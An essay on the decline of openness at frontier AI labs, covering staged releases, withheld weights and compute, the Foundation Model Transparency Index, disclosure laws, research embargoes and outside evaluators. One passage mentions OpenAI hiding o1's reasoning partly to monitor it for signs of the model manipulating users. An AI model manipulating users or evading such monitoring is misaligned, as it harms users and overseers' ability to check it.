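Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed its attempt to set norms, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they release. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers.

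OpenAI's partners found some grounds for concern. In a study by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and regarded the small gain in credibility over the half-size version, released in August, as a reason to go ahead. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's longer report on the episode, presented the gaps between releases as time to study risks and benefits.

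The staged release of GPT-2 doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or whether the model was never very dangerous. It does show that OpenAI could keep little secret by withholding the weights and code after publishing the method. Several groups reproduced the model within six months, and the public didn't get a replica sooner mainly because those groups chose not to release one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example of how fragile staged release is. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company offered access through its own servers.

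### GPT-3 and paid access

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper gave the dimensions and main training settings for all eight sizes of the model, along with the share of training data from each source. About 60% was filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

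About 16% of the training mix came from two collections of books identified in the paper only as Books1 and Books2, so outsiders could not assemble the same material.

| Item | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published | Published |
| Training data | Public datasets | Sources and proportions published, full dataset withheld |
| Training compute | Published | Published |
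| Training method | Published | Published |
| Code | Published | Training code withheld |
| Weights | Not in the paper, but cheap to reproduce | Withheld |

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a private trial of an application programming interface (API), a service that lets customers send text to a model on the developer's computers and get its response without receiving the model's weights. OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research, most organizations couldn't afford to run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service but could not take back published weights.

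OpenAI had given only safety reasons for withholding GPT-2, but it also cited revenue for withholding GPT-3. From then on, both reasons favored keeping the weights private, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private even after BigScience, an international group of researchers, published BLOOM, a model of about the same size, in 2022. By then, preventing misuse was a weaker reason to withhold them.

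The API hid little about how OpenAI had trained GPT-3, because the paper had already described most of the method.

### How GPT-3's methods spread

In 2022 Cottier also compared nine models, most of them similar to GPT-3, and recorded which details their developers had published. He then estimated how much time or money particular disclosures had saved, or could have saved, later teams. He drew on papers, project records and conversations with researchers, and gave each estimate as a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value.

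Nearly all the developers had published their algorithms and settings. Five of the nine had kept their training code private, and only one had released its full dataset. Cottier looked most closely at how GPT-3 influenced two projects, GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-175B. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers co-founded by Leahy, released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, in February 2022. Meta released OPT-175B, its attempt to match GPT-3, that May.

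| Information about GPT-3 | Available? | Project | Estimated effect, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Yes | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved 2 weeks (0 to 6 weeks) |
| Settings | Yes | A full-size replica | Saved 8% of the computing cost (1% to 20%) |
| Training code | No | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
| Training code | No | OPT-175B | Cost 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Large datasets and the code to process them | No | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |

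Cottier reached the 8% figure in three steps:

1. A researcher at a company told him that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's total computing cost. His own guess was 35%.
2. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which produced an average of about 16%.
3. He halved this because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models.

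Cottier put the computing cost of replicating GPT-3 at about $6 million and the saving at about $440,000. These figures depend heavily on his intuition and one researcher's experience, so the ranges are more useful than the midpoints. Even the top of the range for the saving is a fifth of the computing cost, which would be a small obstacle for a government.

Publication also helped some groups more than others. Cottier thought that publishing GPT-3's code would have helped EleutherAI about four times as much as Meta, which had more engineers and more experienced ones. He was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers' later models by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. A well-funded state program with experienced staff would have resembled Meta more than EleutherAI, so withholding code would probably have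 delayed it by weeks.

But OPT-175B came two years after GPT-3, even though most of the method was public. Settings and code account for only a few weeks of that gap. Much of the rest probably came from the cost of the chips, the shortage of people who could run such large training jobs, and the time other companies took to decide that the effort was worthwhile. Cottier's estimates also leave out the time saved by basic ideas such as the transformer, which all these teams already had.

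Outsiders also helped one another. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own. It had also assembled a large public dataset, the Pile, without outside funding. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, which it then shared with other researchers. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. People trying to match a closed model share the tools, data and smaller models they make along the way, and each of these makes the next attempt easier. A developer that withholds its weights and code can therefore still lose its lead gradually, even without a leak.

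A cascade also needs people who want to share. Meta and BigScience released their models partly in protest at the restrictions on others, and Cottier expected this reaction to continue for at least five years. But Google had released T5 and then withheld its later language models, LaMDA and PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that the main reason was ethical concerns and that managers were genuinely worried about misuse. Cottier thought commercial secrecy would also matter more as models improved, and was 70% confident that the three leading developers would, on average, be more closed in each following year than in 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that gave no details of its architecture, training data or compute.

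## Architecture, data and compute withheld since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's test results at length and its construction in one paragraph. OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-4, a transformer, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) using public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. The report gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

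OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's architecture, data and compute: "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which detail. Safety could explain withholding the training method, but it is harder to see what harm the public could do by knowing the number of chips. A full list of the training data could also have invited copyright claims, a possible motive that OpenAI did not mention. Anthropic later settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

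Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the omissions in an interview with The Verge the day after GPT-4's release. He said that nearly all of OpenAI had worked on the model for a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He considered safety a less pressing reason than competition for the moment, but expected it to become more important. Asked about the company's earlier openness, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email to Musk, which treated openness as temporary.

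### What OpenAI still published about GPT-4

The GPT-4 report does contain some mathematics. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones, and it used this formula:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and *C* is the training compute. OpenAI found the constants *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to smaller models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Because *b* is negative, the loss falls as compute grows, but it never drops below *c*. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss very accurately.

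The GPT-4 Technical Report includes a chart of loss against compute, but it doesn't show how much compute GPT-4 took. OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and plotted the other models as fractions of it, so the horizontal axis would be the same whether training took 10²⁴ calculations or 10²⁶. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders could not train a model and compare the results.

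Still, rivals learned that the largest training runs could be predictable. A company or government deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one would want to know this, even if it didn't have the method.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared within weeks of GPT-4, criticized OpenAI's report for omitting almost everything needed to understand the model's architecture. It calculated that one very large design would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of text, roughly 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. It therefore guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, but readers could not check this against OpenAI's report.

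### The hidden reasoning of o1

OpenAI began to withhold part of its models' output in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Customers paid for this reasoning but saw only a summary of it.

OpenAI gave several reasons in its announcement for not showing users the model's unfiltered reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, trying to manipulate a user. That would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see text that hadn't been filtered. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a factor.

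The competitive reason is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model trained only on the correct answers to hard problems learns much less than one trained on every step of the solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and used R1's written reasoning to train several smaller models, which then reasoned far better than before.

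OpenAI's wish to keep rivals from copying o1 better explains why it hid the model's reasoning from outsiders than monitoring does. Monitoring was a reason to leave the reasoning unfiltered, but OpenAI could still have shown the text to independent safety researchers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers ask 100 questions about each company and its flagship model, and the company earns one point for each adequate answer.

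*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its questions into three groups. The 34 "upstream" questions cover what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data and the compute used in the final training run. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture and how the company tested it. The other 36, called "downstream", cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and which uses the company forbids.

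Two researchers score every answer separately, then discuss their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct it or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points that year.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 |
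| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025 they made many of the questions stricter. A company could previously earn a point for writing that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also relaxed a few requirements. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

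The 2025 edition also included xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and all four scored poorly. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop from 58. The stricter questions probably explain part of the rest.

Some companies became more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ calculations, but it gave no figure for its new model in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to compile the two companies' 2025 reports from public sources. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined to take part in 2025, and one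 unnamed company said its team was too busy.

The French company Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, followed by Meta's with 29 and OpenAI's with 14. Google lost 6 points, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, which shows that a company can answer even the stricter questions if it wants to. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

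Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. On average they earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the points about the model and 49% of the downstream points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Nine of the thirteen companies named their compute supplier, but no other upstream question got an adequate answer from a large majority of them.

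The upstream questions matter most for the openness argument, because the answers could help another developer build a model. A company can raise its overall score by publishing its usage policies without telling a rival anything useful. The low upstream scores of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore better evidence about the openness advantage than their overall scores.

OpenAI's score was for o3, a successor to o1. The table compares OpenAI's disclosures about o3 with those about two earlier models.

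| | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 | o3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published | Transformer, with size withheld | No points for information about the model's design |
| Data, compute, method and code | Mostly published, except the full dataset and the training code | Brief description of data and method, nothing on compute | At most 3 of 34 upstream points |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

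Besides OpenAI, Stanford CRFM lists Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI as the companies with no points for model information, which includes size and architecture. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading companies no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for some of their most expensive models.

Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that few gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how many test questions had also been in the training data. OpenAI had at least acknowledged such an overlap in the GPT-3 paper.

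The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest.

### Meta and the open-weight models

Meta was the most prominent American company to release the weights of its best models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that it could do so because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta's Llama 2 ranked first in the first edition of the index, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta's score then fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

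Meta became less transparent before it stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model. Its transparency score of 31 was for Llama 4, which anyone could download. In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited safety and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark, without the weights.

Other companies still release open-weight models. The five developers in the 2025 index that did so scored higher on average than the eight that did not, largely because of high scores for IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models.

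Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. On September 1, 2026, the four highest-ranked models in the comparison Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. However, Mozilla also reported that a major US lab had returned to open weights that summer.

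The most open developers are often outside the industry. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The project shows that publicly funded AI research can be far more open than research at the frontier labs, though it is not a state program in the sense used here because the work was not classified.

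### What outsiders got wrong about compute

After companies stopped publishing their training compute, outsiders began to estimate it, and their estimates for Anthropic's Claude models were usually too high. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, charted how the loss of the company's models had fallen over time. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's chart the month before and had proposed that labs pause at agreed levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan noted that labs rarely share such data.

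In the same article, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). He attributed this to better algorithms, which had improved the models more than extra compute had.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, revised his within a day, in a comment on backslashN's (2026) *backslashN's Shortform*. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models first took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. His reasoning relied partly on what it should cost Anthropic to run a model, given its prices and likely profit margins:

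1. He assumed that the chips did useful work at about 60% to 70% of their theoretical speed while serving customers.
2. From that and the price, he inferred a model that used about 650 billion parameters at a time.
3. A model of that size would normally need a certain amount of training data and therefore of compute.

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov guessed that the chips ran at about 40% of their theoretical speed. That would make each answer more expensive to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. He lowered his estimate of the model's size to about 450 billion parameters and halved his estimate of the hardware Anthropic used to train it, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Several of his assumptions could be wrong in ways that cancel out, and the disclosure does not show which ones were. It also covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the largest,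 Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Total spending doesn't reveal how much compute went into training a model either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. The rest would have gone to experiments, serving customers and other uses, and an outsider can't tell how much went to each.

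Kaplan's article also shows why the loss that companies had kept secret was a poor guide to a model's ability. He scored several models on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities and compared the scores with each model's loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
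| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practices tasks and whatever works is strengthened. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the capability scores came from tests run in different configurations, and that each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's.

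According to Radar Digital, the nonprofit evaluator METR used a single chart that OpenAI published to estimate that the loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it had between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in the models' measured abilities had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Government officials who believed the overestimates may have thought that catching up would take more chips than it really does. Some readers of Anthropic's disclosure concluded from the new figure that a secret project could train a dangerous model with less hardware than international monitors would look for. But no one can tell from the figure how Anthropic did it. If better algorithms account for most of the progress, as Kaplan wrote, then the companies still withhold the information that a closed program most needs. Extra chips would make up for the missing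 information only to the extent that scale can replace better methods.

Even outsiders given access to a company can publish only part of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

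Anthropic has also begun to publish some internal figures voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. These figures could help the public judge how fast the company is moving, but would be of little use to a rival trying to train a model.

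### What laws make companies disclose

Lawmakers have started to require disclosure, mainly to protect the public and copyright holders, and not to help researchers.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later adjustments such as reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report summarizing their risk assessments when they release a new model above the compute threshold, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. SB 53 does not require them to publish architecture, training data or compute, and it allows them to redact trade secrets as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

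If most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, they would fall below SB 53's threshold, and its duty to publish a report on each new model would not cover them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. But another company could avoid the duty by training more efficiently, and outsiders would struggle to check its figures.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training content. Companies that released models earlier have until August 2027. Under the EU's template, companies must list the main public datasets, describe private and licensed data in general terms, and list the most heavily used websites, usually the top 10% by the amount of content taken from them. They do not have to disclose individual works, the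 exact proportions in the final mix, or the rules for filtering it. The summary might show a copyright holder that a company copied a particular website, but it is not detailed enough for another lab to rebuild the dataset.

The EU also requires companies to keep technical documentation of their models, including architecture, parameter count and training compute, and to give it to regulators on request. Regulators must protect the trade secrets in it. EU regulators can therefore learn facts about a model that the public and other governments cannot.

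Financial law, by contrast, is meant to inform investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with audited accounts, its main risks and its important contracts. An AI company would have to reveal how much it depends on a few suppliers and, if the amount is large enough to matter to investors, what it pays for computing power. It can black out parts of contracts that would harm it if competitors saw them, and it does not have to explain how it trained any particular model. An investor could learn the total cost of Anthropic's chips from such a filing, but would still have to guess, as Nesov did, how many of them trained a given version of Claude.

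## Fewer and later research papers since 2023

A research paper describes an idea that other people can build into their own models, while a report on a model such as GPT-4 describes one product. A closed state program that depends on reading other people's work would therefore be hurt more by losing papers than by losing model reports. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have become slower and more selective about publishing papers, though it is harder to show that they publish fewer.

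### Google's waiting rules

Google had published more of the techniques behind language models than any other company. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had told staff in February that the company would now publish papers only after turning the work into products. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which relies on Google's transformer architecture, in November 2022.

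A rule like this sets no end date, so an idea that never becomes a product might never be published, even if someone else could have used it. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) gives the example of RISC, a simpler design for computer processors. IBM came up with it in 1975 but had no commercial use for it and set it aside. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley learned of it and spent years developing it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now contains a RISC-based processor.

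By April 2025, Google DeepMind had reportedly added a fixed delay before publishing some papers. The Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in a research training program, the same Financial Times story reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

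Any scientist at DeepMind would know the publication rules first-hand, and some of the seven still worked there, though seven people can't represent a whole lab and those who have left may hold a grudge.

The scientists thought the rules were meant to protect the company's lead. Former researchers also described growing caution about papers that might make Gemini, Google's flagship model, look worse or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. The first motive would hold back papers that help competitors build models, such as one on a better training method. A rival program would lose little by not seeing a paper on Gemini's weaknesses, which would mostly help customers and critics.

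Suppose a DeepMind team writes up a new training method in January, and a competent rival needs two months to read the paper, test the method and start using it. A six-month embargo would delay the rival's use of the method from March to September, extending DeepMind's head start from two months to eight. A state program that read every paper on the day it appeared would face the same delay. Either could shorten it by finding the method independently, which is more likely when several well-funded labs are working on the same problem.

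Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind had ended an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine the company now releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. But the embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, and a paper on a biology tool may not count as one. It is more likely to apply to papers like the one that introduced the transformer.

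### Staff told to keep quiet

In February 2024 Albergotti reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive reacted as if the question were crazy. The article doesn't name the executive or the companies that had told staff to stop publishing, so readers can't tell from it how common the practice was.

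Daniel Zhang, who manages policy work at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. A count of papers would not show this change. Zhang's description fits the companies' low transparency scores on what goes into their models.

Some people in the industry also thought the change was bad for research. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, said it had dampened academic work, and that the most successful AI companies were largely building on ideas from Google or universities. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, warned that without publicly funded computing power, a very small group would end up with "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish". In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy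 Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging researchers not to work for Big Tech and urging academics to publish more of their work openly.

### What the companies still publish

The frontier labs still publish research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six leading American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes technical and policy work on making AI less harmful or more dependable.

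| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety and reliability as a share of the total | 15% | 12% |

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 generative AI papers, with an average of 78 citations each, and the universities had 3,578, with an average of 22. Google DeepMind accounted for 58% of the companies' citations. OpenAI had 64 papers and Anthropic had 62, or about one a month each.

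That is a small output for two companies of their importance, especially since the count includes research posts on their websites as well as formal papers. The count probably understates Meta's output, because the researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's own site. The citation totals are also a poor measure of how open the companies are now, because older papers have had more time to be cited. Much of Google's lead probably comes from papers it published before it changed its rules. The totals cover the whole period, so they can't show whether the companies published less after 2023.

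The counts are more useful for showing which subjects the companies publish on. Their safety papers increasingly focus on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing models before release. Their interest in bias has declined. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-stakes in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

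Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this neglect, because a company may not want to publicize findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. But universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, also neglected these areas, which made up only 6% of their papers. This may be partly because the companies hold the necessary data, including logs of users' conversations and incident reports. Anthropic, for instance, has a tool called Clio for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, but it covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not businesses that connect to the model through its API.

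These gaps matter a great deal to the public but much less to a rival developer. A government lab trying to train a frontier model would learn little from a study of whether chatbots mislead patients.

### Safety research that stays inside

A company has less reason to hide safety research than a new training method, but it may still not publish all of it. Anthropic told Albergotti that it was still committed to publishing all of its safety research, and that it held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. However, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. Another senior researcher there later said that people were generally very free to publish, though teams weighed a paper's usefulness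 against the effort of writing it.

People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, wrote that it published most of its research on risks to human survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a much broader category that included work on hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick models. Gao also conceded that an average colleague might feel pressure that Gao did not. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that would have drawn attention to risks to human survival. A former policy researcher said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the past few years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

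This is good evidence that some safety research stays internal. It is weak evidence about why. The essay puts most of the unpublished work down to innocent causes:

- Writing a good paper takes time, and staff under pressure to ship the next model may prefer to put a finding to use.
- Much safety work is engineering, made up of small improvements that don't seem worth a paper.
- A few results would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around the safeguards of a model that is already in use.
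- Early findings can cause false alarms.
- Some researchers worry that if future models train on papers about misbehaving AI, they will be more likely to misbehave.

The essay also describes less innocent reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". A company might want customers to see it as the only safe lab, or to be the first to comply when the law gets stricter. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, so that nobody can ask why the company isn't using it. These are mostly hypotheses about AI companies, and the best evidence for them comes from another industry. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, published in April 2025, people who worked on self-driving cars described safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge. Some also feared that sharing crash data would reveal how they had designed their systems. But a self-driving car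 company has to satisfy regulators before its cars can go on the road, so safety knowledge is worth more to it than to a company selling a chatbot.

Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it then turned language models into chatbots that millions of people would pay for. A lab that published all its safety research could accidentally reveal a similar technique. A cautious lab would withhold any safety work that might also improve capabilities, but a state program would still learn something useful from any such work the lab published by mistake.

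The companies may share with one another some of what they withhold from the public. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. From what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with those problems, and it is unclear how binding it is.

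### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders who examine a lab's models can also make its internal findings public, if the lab allows it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The companies took a harder line in private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and might take its secrets to a competitor. One idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to ban anyone embedded at one lab from working at another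 at the same time, which would also stop an evaluator from comparing the two.

A third person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said that the facts a lab considers its most valuable secrets are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A dispute over trade secrets can then become a dispute over the evidence for the evaluator's conclusion.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms until they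 had learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent and is already in use at some labs. If so, at least some labs had already accepted looser terms than those Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking.

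Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't share all safety-relevant information with the public because some would help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, quotes company terms under which Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long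 as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. But evaluators also have reasons to accommodate companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that the published version omitted some interesting supporting details without marking each omission. METR also wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the project's design, which gave companies the option of a silent exit.

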